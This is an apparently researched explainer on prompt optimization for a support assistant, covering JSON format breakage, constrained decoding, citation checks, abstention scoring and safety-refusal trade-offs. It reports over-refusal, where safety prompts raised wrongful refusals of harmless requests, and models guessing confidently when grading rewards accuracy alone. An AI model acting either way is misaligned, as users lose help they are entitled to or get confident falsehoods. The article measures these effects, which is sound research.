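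| HotpotQA test set | Cap | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No extractable object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No extractable object | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression, citation (points) | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net regression, citation (points) | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
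| Correct abstention | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Correct abstention | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

When the token limit was high enough, the optimized prompts led to far more correct answers than the seed prompt, with citation and abstention about as good. Net regression on citation, abstention and length never exceeded half a point. MIPROv2 had the lowest accuracy of the three at 200 tokens but the highest at 1,024.

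The 200-token cap also applied during the search, so every truncated reply lowered the prompt's score. The optimizers still selected these prompts because reasoning added more correct answers than truncation removed. Reasoning left fewer tokens for the answer, but this appeared in the target metric only as a somewhat smaller gain.

### What stayed broken

Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens did not restore the format. The prompts still told the model to output only a JSON object, but it put reasoning before the object in 25.7% of replies with TextGrad's prompts, 38.9% with GEPA's and 62.2% with MIPROv2's, compared with 2.7% with the seed prompt. The optimized prompts also produced longer replies, which are slower and more expensive. One reply in ten exceeded 85 tokens with the seed prompt; with the optimized prompts, that threshold was 235 to 355 tokens.

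Han and Kim also tested whether requirements failed because the optimizer had deleted them. In 61 of 63 cases, the requirement's key phrase was still in the optimized prompt, yet 27 of those 61 showed a regression. Locking the wording of the format rule would therefore have helped a developer almost not at all here. However, the test only looked for a fixed string, so it would miss a rewrite that kept the phrase but contradicted it elsewhere in the prompt. An instruction to reason step by step, for example, comes close to contradicting a format rule that says "nothing else".

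How much this matters to the support company depends on its parser. Haiku usually wrapped its JSON in a code fence, so 90.4% of the seed prompt's HotpotQA replies failed the strict check before any optimization. The optimized prompts did better on this check, with 19.2% of replies passing for GEPA, 32.7% for MIPROv2 and 63.6% for TextGrad at the 200-token cap. A website that required pure JSON could not have relied on the seed prompt. If the website's code removed fences but allowed no other deviation, most replies would work with the seed prompt, but many would fail with the optimized ones. A fully lenient parser with a generous token cap would accept every reply.

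### How far the result carries

The evidence for truncation is strong, even though Han and Kim did this analysis after seeing the results. The exact length of the failed replies points to the cap, and raising the cap removed the failures. The evidence that other systems would behave the same way is much weaker, because it comes from one task model. A planned replication with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) did not take place. The runs were also small, exploring between 1 and 10 distinct prompts each. Han and Kim estimate that the study could reliably detect only a net regression of about 15 points or more, so they could have missed moderate damage to a requirement.

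The effect also appeared in only one task. On SQuAD 2.0, optimization raised exact match from 35.0% to between 72% and 78%, and no replies were cut off. Violations of the rule to abstain when a question has no answer fell by 2.0 to 5.7 points, even though the optimizers had seen only answerable questions. On IFEval, the seed prompt already scored 90.8%, and the optimizers could not improve on it. A few groups of IFEval instructions met the preregistered criterion for regression, but each of those results came from one to three test items, and Han and Kim do not treat them as evidence.

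### Do format rules lower accuracy?

The seed prompt forbade any text outside the object, and none of its four rules mentions a field for reasoning, so the model may have had nowhere to work out a question that needs two facts. If so, the optimizers' rewrites raised accuracy by adding reasoning, which undid a loss that the format rule had caused. Han and Kim did not test reasoning on its own, but researchers have been arguing since 2024 about whether format rules reduce accuracy.

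*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the argument by comparing plain-text answers with answers in JSON and similar formats. On reasoning problems, the models of the time mostly did worse under format rules, and stricter rules generally did more harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on the Last Letter task in JSON mode because every reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, format restrictions often improved scores.

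Kurt's reply disputed the comparison. He works at .txt, which develops tools for structured output, so he has an interest in the result. But his main objection is easy to check. The plain-text and JSON conditions used different prompts, and one of the JSON prompts required Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With better-matched prompts, Kurt found that structured replies scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks, for instance 77% against 73% on Last Letter.

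Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated Kurt's tests and confirmed that better prompts removed the loss from structured output for Llama 3 8B, but found that a loss remained for GPT-4o-mini on one of the three tasks. On that task, which requires tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gap grew to 92.7% against 65.9%. The model did about equally well with and without structure on the other two tasks.

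More recent work separates asking for a format in the prompt from enforcing it while the model writes, which the early studies mixed together. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% with no format request, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore appeared without enforcement. Lee and colleagues used other ways to extract the answer when a reply did not parse, so broken syntax does not explain the loss.

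Lee and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Han and Kim's task model, and found that its accuracy was 1.2 points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format. Their formats, however, included a field for reasoning before the answer. The two studies are compatible if Haiku's accuracy falls because it has no place to reason, rather than because of JSON itself. If so, a simple repair for the support assistant would be to add a "reasoning" field before "answer" and have the website ignore it. An optimizer could then encourage reasoning without breaking the format. The repair would fail under a tight cap on output length, because neither kind of parser could use a JSON object cut off halfway through its first field.

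Moving the reasoning out of the formatted reply helped most of the open-weight models. When Lee and colleagues let a model answer freely and then asked it to reformat the answer in a second request, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad first helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Reformatting in a second request roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposed a version that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely within a single reply until it produces a trigger token, after which software enforces the format.

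### How constrained decoding guarantees syntax

The enforcing software uses constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software keeps track of the position in the schema and works out which tokens could legally come next. It sets the probability of all others to zero, scales up the rest so that they add to 1, and picks the next token from those. For a token $t$ with original probability $p(t)$, the new probability is

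$$q(t)=\frac{p(t)}{Z}\ \text{ if the schema allows } t,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $Z$ is the total original probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the support assistant has just written "refused" and a colon. The model assigns 60% probability to a quotation mark that would begin the word "no", 30% to false and 10% to true. The schema allows only true or false, so $Z$ is 0.4, and the probabilities become 75% for false and 25% for true. This makes the schema violation impossible, but the schema contains no information about whether the assistant should have refused.

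Commercial model providers now offer constrained decoding as an option. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON with the required fields and types. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported a perfect score on the company's own tests of complicated schemas, where an older model without the feature scored below 40%. According to OpenAI, the guarantee doesn't hold if the model refuses the request, in which case the refusal arrives in a separate field, or if the reply is cut off. Constrained decoding would therefore not have ensured valid JSON when a reply hit Han and Kim's 200-token cap in the middle of the object. The support company's website would also have to look for refusals outside its own "refused" field.

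### Why two papers draw opposite lessons from one formula

Whether enforcement makes answers worse is still in dispute. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability that a model under constrained decoding writes a particular valid reply $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_T}$$

No $Z$ can exceed 1, so $q(y)$ is never smaller than $p(y)$. If the correct reply has a probability of 0.36 and two of its steps have $Z$ values of 0.8 and 0.9, with all the others at 1, its probability rises to 0.36/0.72, or 0.5. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enforcement cannot lower accuracy as long as the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. In one of the paper's tests on Last Letter, models reasoned freely and then put the answer into JSON. Enforcement, which also limited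 the answer to four letters, improved accuracy for all six models, by 1.1 to 2.7 points. These gains are small compared with the effect of prompt wording, which changed accuracy by up to 10 points.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same formula but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that a model would often begin with something like "The answer", and may give an opening brace very little probability. Enforcing the format makes the model start with the brace and continue from an opening it would rarely have produced. In their example, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a single "answer" field. It writes a valid object containing 27, the value of 2x − 1. When it writes an unrestricted draft first, it gives the correct value, 14.

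The two positions are compatible once the scoring rule is clear. A hypothetical model starts its reply in prose 90% of the time and is right in 95% of those cases. It starts with a brace the other 10% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases. Enforcement makes it always start with the brace.

| | No enforcement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, strict parser | 4% | 40% |
| Correct, lenient parser | 89.5% | 40% |

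Enforcing JSON gives a website that reads only JSON ten times as many useful replies, but it loses more than half of the correct answers the model could give in plain prose. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so their theorem covers only the first row of the table.

Reddy and colleagues recommend writing a draft freely and then applying constrained decoding with the draft in view. This raised the share of replies that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%, averaged over six models and four sets of problems. Part of the improvement may come simply from the chance to reason. In the equation example, the schema without a draft left the model no room to work through the problem.

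### Valid objects with wrong values

A reply that does not parse causes a visible error that someone can investigate, but a well-formed object with a wrong value passes every syntax check. Constrained decoding can replace the first kind of failure with the second. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this in small models meant to run on phones and laptops. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Valid but wrong replies rose from about half of all replies to 88.9%.

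Ray's sharpest example is a calendar task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 meeting requests into JSON objects with a title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When the format was only described in the prompt, every object was valid and 91.5% were correct in all fields. When the schema was enforced, every object was still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 failures, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would accept without an error.

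This result is hard to attribute to enforcement in general. If the software had permitted everything the model wrote without constraints, it would have removed nothing, every $Z$ would have been 1, and accuracy would have been the same. Something else must have differed between the two conditions, perhaps the spacing or the order of the fields. That the errors were concentrated in a single field also suggests a specific fault. Other models in the study reacted differently, and SmolLM2 became more accurate under enforcement. Larger models can have such faults too. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics problems when software enforced an XML format, because it filled the answer field with placeholder text about solving the problem. It did not have this problem with JSON.

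A schema can rule out some wrong values if the developer knows in advance what a correct one looks like. Nguyen and colleagues call this a validity constraint and found that it improved accuracy more consistently than enforcing the format alone. For the support assistant, the software could build a schema for each question that allows only the IDs of the passages the search step fetched. The assistant could then never cite a document that does not exist, although it could still cite the wrong one.

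A company that optimizes prompts should include the parser, the token cap and any constrained decoding in its scoring function, with the same settings as on the live website. Han and Kim recommend reporting the rate of unparseable and truncated replies next to the target metric. Adding format enforcement only after the search is risky, because a prompt like MIPROv2's gets its score from replies that often begin with reasoning. Forcing replies to start with an opening brace would remove that reasoning and could remove much of the accuracy gain.

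## What happens to citations and supported claims

Even when a schema limits the support assistant's citations to the fetched passages, the cited document may not support the answer. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return an annual plan. The company extended the period from 30 to 45 days last year and forgot to update its help pages. The search step fetches D14, which still gives 30 days, and D22, which covers only monthly plans. Each of these replies could arrive as valid JSON:

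| Reply | Correct? | Do the passages support it? | Does the cited document exist? | Does the cited document support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "45 days", citing D14 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "30 days", citing D14 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "30 days", citing D22 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An accuracy score based on the current policy gives credit only to "45 days", which the model may have remembered from its training data or guessed. Yet "30 days" with a citation to D14 follows the system prompt best, and anyone who opens D14 can see where the error came from. Commey (2026) argues in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that people who use a system to look things up often care more about verifying an answer than about correctness alone.

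### How evaluators measure support

The simplest test is a program that looks for citations. Han and Kim's citation check, which works this way, would pass all three replies above because D14 and D22 both exist. Commey's program also looks for words that a good answer should take from the source. If the expected words are "30 days", the program catches "45 days" but still accepts the reply that cites the wrong document. It might also reject a reply that says "thirty days".

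Someone has to read the cited passage to catch a wrong citation. Evaluators can then report citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany, and citation recall, the share of claims that have a supporting citation. If a reply makes four claims and cites a document for three of them, but only two of those citations support their claims, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2. A prompt that tells the assistant to cite only when it is sure can raise precision and lower recall, so evaluators need both numbers.

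Groundedness is usually scored as the share of claims that the supplied text supports ("entails"). This score ignores citations and treats every claim as equally important, though a wrong refund period harms the customer more than a wrong menu label. It also favors short replies. A detailed answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 90%, while a single supported sentence scores 100% even if it doesn't answer the customer's question.

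The model judges that usually check these claims are often wrong. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested them on six public datasets that pair claims or answers with evidence. Half the items in each were supported, so random guessing would get about 50% right. GPT-5 mini got between 77% and 83% right on four of the datasets but only 63.8% on RAGTruth, which is the closest to the support assistant's task because it contains answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. A panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat judges that debated each item for two rounds got 65.8%.

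On RAGTruth, GPT-5 mini accepted 83.7% of the supported answers. Given its overall accuracy, it must have flagged only about 44% of the unsupported ones. If it accepted the other 56%, and a share $g$ of an assistant's answers is really supported, the judge will report a share of

$$0.837\,g+0.561\,(1-g).$$

Suppose a rewritten prompt lowers $g$ from 90% to 70%. The judge's figure then falls from 80.9% to 75.4%, so a 20-point loss looks like 5.5 points. A company can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers and measuring the judge's error rates on it. The sample needs to include answers from both prompts, because a rewrite that changes the style of the answers may also change how often the judge errs.

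Ji's results also favor judging one claim at a time. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, GPT-5 mini accepted 87.5% of the supported claims. Ji also joined WiCE claims in groups of four and counted a group as supported only if the evidence supported all four. GPT-5 mini accepted 0.2% of the fully supported groups, while a judge that applied the same standard to each claim independently would accept about 59% (0.875⁴).

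The judges' confidence is little help in finding their errors. When judges on the panel reported confidence of 90% or more, they were right only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than when they reported 60% to 70%. Ji also tried to improve the panel with a GEPA-style optimizer that rewrote its prompts. The best rewrite gained 5.8 points on held-out examples and 5.0 points in a replication, but the first gain was not statistically reliable once Ji allowed for having tested seven alternatives. The panel misjudged 49 of the 120 held-out items under every version of the prompts.

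Evaluators can test groundedness without a judge by removing the passage that contains the answer, as Han and Kim did for some of their questions, and counting how often the assistant says it can't answer. As with tests of refusals of harmful requests, they also need to include questions that the assistant should answer. An assistant that declines when it has no evidence may still add unsupported details when it has a relevant passage.

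### Why counting correct answers rewards guessing

Suppose the search step finds nothing useful, and the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They compare the models to students who bluff on an exam because a blank gets no marks.

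"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so guessing it has a higher expected score than abstaining. The result also applies to systems that search documents, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search fails.

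A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-L(1-p)$ on average. This is better than the zero for abstaining only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1, answering pays only above 50% confidence. To set the threshold at some other level $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$, which is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. The average scores for answering are:

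| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss how companies train and choose models, but a prompt optimizer chooses among prompts in the same way. Suppose the passages answer 70 of 100 validation questions. With a cautious prompt, the model gets those 70 right and abstains on the other 30, scoring 0.70. With a bolder prompt, it also gets the 70 right but guesses on the rest, with a 10% chance of being right each time. The bolder prompt scores 0.73 on average, so the optimizer keeps it, and the company gets about 3 more correct answers and 27 more wrong ones. With a one-point penalty for each error, the cautious prompt would still score 0.70, but the bolder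 one would average 0.46.

A developer can get a similar effect by including questions that the passages don't answer and giving full credit for abstaining on them. If the model estimates a 60% chance that the passages contain no answer and a 10% chance that its best guess is right, abstaining has the higher expected score. The score doesn't reward abstaining in this way if the validation set contains only answerable questions, as Han and Kim's did on their two question-answering tasks.

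### What accuracy would reject

OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this example to show how ranking models by accuracy can favor guessing. They also tested whether a developer who judges changes by accuracy would reject one that reduces errors.

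With the change, a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table uses the scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* for four models at or near the frontier in late 2025. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the share of correct answers gives the error rate.

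| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Net score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the change based on accuracy alone but accept it based on the net score. It reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its correct answers by 7. However, SimpleQA tests recall and supplies no passages, so the size of this tradeoff may be quite different for the support assistant.

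Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which means stating in the question how errors and abstentions will be graded. When they told the models that abstaining would earn partial credit, the models abstained more as the credit rose. The consistency check then improved the score at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, they had it choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. A support company could similarly write a confidence threshold into its system prompt and score candidates with the matching penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede that grading without a stated rubric is closer to real use, because customers rarely say how sure they want an answer to be.

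### Other explanations, and the risk of too much caution

Incentives are one of several proposed explanations for hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, and evidence that training on human ratings teaches models to agree with people. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination isn't inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. These explanations are compatible, and a company that uses someone else's model can't do much about its training, but it can decide how to score its own prompts.

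Researchers have tested the incentive by training models with different rewards. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy but stopped models from abstaining at all, as the theory predicts. Also penalizing errors, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, often made models abstain on every question. Moderate rewards for abstaining may avoid this. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), they reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

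These experiments changed the models' weights. A prompt search leaves the weights alone, but it could reach the same useless result. If a task model has a 40% chance of being right on every question, and right answers earn 1 point while wrong answers lose 1, answering everything scores an average of −0.2 per question and declining everything scores 0. By that score, an optimizer would be right to choose a prompt that never answers. Without the consistency check, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

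A single penalty also applies the same caution to every question, whether the customer asks about a large refund or the color of a button. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) raises this objection to training with fixed penalties. It adds that an earlier method, which put the desired confidence level in the prompt, failed to teach models to behave differently at different levels. Developers who write a confidence threshold into a system prompt should therefore check that changing the number changes the replies.

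A short prompt search will not necessarily find the guessing strategy. In Han and Kim's experiment, abstention on HotpotQA was about as good after optimization as before once replies were allowed to be long enough, even though the target metric never rewarded it.

### Five hand-written prompts on two small models

Commey's own experiment shows how much citation performance can change when someone adds reasonable-sounding instructions to a prompt. He wrote the prompts by hand, without an optimizer. He ran compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models from 2024, on a desktop computer and tested each on three suites of 30 cases. In the extraction suite, the model must return data as raw JSON. In the citation suite, it answers questions about supplied text, and its answers are checked for citation markers and expected words. The instruction suite checks requirements such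 as bullet counts, exact wording and refusals.

Each model ran every suite under five conditions. The baseline was a task prompt with a minimal system prompt. The other four added a short wrapper about following instructions, a list of generic rules at the end of the user's prompt, a full "improved" system prompt, or general guidance that explicitly preserved the JSON, format and source-only requirements. A case passed only if it met all its checks.

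| Cases passed, out of 30 | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full prompt | Guidance that preserves requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, citation | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instruction | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, citation | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instruction | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

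With generic rules, Qwen's extraction passes rose from 4 to 22, while its citation passes fell from 26 to 9. The same rules raised Llama's citation passes from 19 to 22. So whether two properties trade off can depend on the model as well as the prompt, and a company that switches models can't assume an old result still holds.

An optimizer that scored prompts on extraction alone would have chosen the full prompt for Qwen and the guidance that preserves requirements for Llama. Citation passes would have dropped from 26 to 16 for Qwen and from 19 to 16 for Llama. Llama's drop is notable because its chosen prompt included an instruction to keep to the sources, but a difference of three cases out of 30 could easily be chance.

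Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large for that explanation. Commey's 95% intervals run from 70% to 95% for the baseline and from 17% to 48% with generic rules. The intervals for Llama's rise from 19 to 22 overlap heavily. All these intervals are probably too narrow, because Commey wrote only 15 of the 30 citation cases by hand and generated the rest as variants from templates. He also ran each case only once per condition.

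Qwen's fall in the citation suite may not mean that its answers became less faithful to their sources. Failures included missing citation markers, missing expected words and answers that didn't follow the rule for unknown information. A reply that drew faithfully on the source but left out the marker would count as a failure. Commey describes the checks as proxies and says that showing unfaithfulness would require human labels, an entailment test or a validated model judge.

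The gains in extraction also look bigger than they would in many products, because the baseline often failed when the models put code fences or explanations around the JSON, which a lenient parser could have handled. Commey warns that his baseline was simple, that a better one might have shrunk or reversed some differences, and that he designed the tasks, prompts and checks himself. The experiment shows that a plausible edit can improve results on one requirement while worsening them on another, but it can't show how often optimizers make such edits.

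### When accuracy and factuality fall together

In *POaaS*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested automated optimizers for improving the prompts of small models that run on phones and similar devices. No larger model is available there to rewrite the prompts, so they used the same model, either Llama 3.2 3B or Llama 3.1 8B, to write candidate prompts, criticize them and perform the task. They compared OPRO with EvoPrompt, which mutates and combines prompts over successive generations, and PromptWizard, which alternates between criticizing and rewriting them.

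The tests used 500 examples from each of six datasets. Three measured accuracy on reasoning and commonsense questions. For the other three, GPT-5 judged whether each answer contained unsupported or contradicted facts, and the factuality score is the percentage that passed. The averages were:

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B factuality | 8B accuracy | 8B factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 63.7 | 44.5 | 70.1 | 51.9 |
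| EvoPrompt | 59.8 | 43.6 | 66.1 | 50.9 |
| OPRO | 57.5 | 42.7 | 63.5 | 49.8 |
| PromptWizard | 48.8 | 41.3 | 54.9 | 48.1 |
| POaaS | 66.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 | 53.3 |

All three optimizers lowered factuality, but they lowered accuracy even more. The search failed, so these results are not evidence that improving accuracy reduces factuality. Shim and colleagues also describe optimizing a separate prompt for each benchmark. If they did, the accuracy and factuality figures come from different prompts, and the experiment can't show how optimizing a prompt for accuracy affects unsupported claims.

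The likely causes are specific to small models. The optimizers added an average of between 2,840 and 4,180 tokens to the prompt in the 3B setting, and a 3-billion-parameter model is probably bad at critiquing its own instructions. PromptWizard's accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, fell from 42.2% to 10.4% with the 3B model. Worse reasoning could explain a drop that large, but so could replies that hit the 512-token output cap or put the answer where the scoring program couldn't find it. Shim and colleagues don't separate these possibilities.

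The drops in factuality were much smaller, between 0.2 and 6.0 points on individual datasets. With 500 examples, a difference of about 6 points between two independent samples near 50% can arise by chance. But every method was tested on the same examples, which makes the comparison more precise, and factuality fell in all 18 comparisons, so a small real decline is plausible. The true decline could be larger than the measured one if GPT-5 missed unsupported claims as often as Ji's judges did.

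POaaS, Shim and colleagues' method, improved both accuracy and factuality for both models. It edits users' questions rather than the system prompt. Depending on the question, it can correct typos, rephrase unclear wording or add up to three short facts. It rejects edits that stray too far from the original and leaves good questions unchanged. The added facts may account for part of the gain in factuality, and the comparison comes from the method's developers. Still, the two measures rose together, as correct answers and valid citations did in Han and Kim's rerun with a higher token cap.

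## How prompts trade safety against helpfulness

An assistant can refuse too much, just as it can abstain too much. Suppose one customer asks the support assistant how to get into a colleague's account without permission, and another asks how to get back into her own account after losing her phone. The assistant should refuse the first and answer the second, but a stricter safety instruction can make it refuse both because both involve getting past a login.

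### Two error rates

Evaluators therefore report both over-refusal and harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers. Refusing everything brings harmful compliance to zero, and a prompt that says "Never refuse" does the same for over-refusal. For this reason, *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026), a study of how models should refuse people in distress, tested its models on harmless requests after some had scored perfectly on harmful ones.

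Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical testing, combines the two rates so that neither trick works:

$$J=\text{share of harmful requests refused}-\text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

J is the share of harmful requests the assistant refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Refusing everything gives 1 − 1 = 0, refusing nothing gives 0 − 0 = 0, and refusing a random 30% of all requests also gives zero on average. J reaches 1 only if the assistant refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. It counts both kinds of error equally, but a company may care much more about one of them.

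### What a safety instruction changes

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a one-sentence safety instruction. The instruction describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that admits its limitations and strictly refuses dangerous, toxic or unethical requests. They tested it on Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google. The requests came from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. They used a larger model to expand the benchmark to 300 pairs and kept 100 for the final test.

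Adding the instruction cut the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered from 26.53% to 13.81%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 11.59% to 19.59%. Per 100 requests of each kind, that is about 13 fewer harmful answers and 8 more wrongful refusals.

Few companies receive harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 requests the same rates would mean 13 fewer harmful answers and about 8,000 more wrongful refusals. The refusal figure is surely too high for the support assistant, because most customers' questions look nothing like the harmless half of a safety benchmark. Still, a developer needs to estimate how common each kind of request is to tell whether an instruction is worth having.

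Barmina and colleagues tried a much longer instruction on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. Their system prompt covers five sensitive subjects, including self-harm and violence, and instructs the model to refuse gently, offer a self-help step, refer the user to professional help and close hopefully. They tested it on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. The table compares the two experiments, with J calculated from the published rates.

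| Model and prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no safety instruction | 73.5% | 11.6% | 0.619 |
| Gemma 3 1B, one-sentence instruction | 86.2% | 19.6% | 0.666 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no system prompt | 59.0% | 13.2% | 0.458 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, PSYCHOSAFE prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 0.545 |

In both experiments, J rose slightly because refusals of harmful requests increased more than refusals of harmless ones. Over-refusal still rose substantially. It nearly doubled with the PSYCHOSAFE prompt, even though that prompt includes instructions to treat educational questions as ordinary ones and to judge a person's intent from context.

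The benefit also depended on the test. On SORRY-Bench, a broader set of harmful requests, Qwen complied with 13.6% of them under the PSYCHOSAFE prompt and 13.2% under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test unrelated to safety, was 57.1% with the PSYCHOSAFE prompt and 62.1% with the generic one. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about the same with both.

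Results from one set of harmful requests can be misleading. Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen on model refusals. It then complied with none of SORRY-Bench's requests as originally worded, and refused only 3.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. But it refused only 17.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, down from 59.0% before fine-tuning. Barmina and colleagues attribute the gap between the two benchmarks to training examples that covered only five subjects. The benchmarks also used different judge models, which may explain part of the gap.

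### Suffixes that improve both rates

The trade-off between the two rates isn't fixed. Dherin and colleagues searched for additions to their safety instruction that would make it act strongly on harmful requests and hardly at all on harmless ones. They used the model's internal calculations to measure how strongly an instruction acts on a given request.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Dherin and colleagues compare the vector for the last token of the user's request when the safety instruction is present, $a_{\text{safe}}$, with the same vector when it is absent, $a_{\text{clean}}$. They show that adding the instruction has the same effect on the next calculation as multiplying the model's weights there by a certain matrix, which they call the safety operator. The instruction's strength is the one eigenvalue of this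 matrix that can differ from 1, which is how far the matrix stretches vectors in one particular direction:

$$\lambda=\frac{\langle a_{\text{safe}},\,a_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{\lVert a_{\text{clean}}\rVert^{2}}$$

If the instruction changes nothing, the two vectors are equal and $\lambda$ is 1. A larger value means a stronger effect. The search then tries to make the following loss as low as possible:

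$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\lambda^{2}\big]+\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[(1-\lambda^{2})^{2}\big]$$

The first term falls as the instruction acts more strongly on harmful requests. The second term grows when the instruction affects harmless requests, and $\rho$ sets how much weight that effect gets.

In a hypothetical example, suffix A gives $\lambda=1.5$ on harmful requests and 1.2 on harmless ones, so its loss is $-2.25+0.194\rho$. Suffix B gives 1.3 and 1.05, so its loss is $-1.69+0.011\rho$. The search selects A if $\rho$ is below about 3 and B if it is higher.

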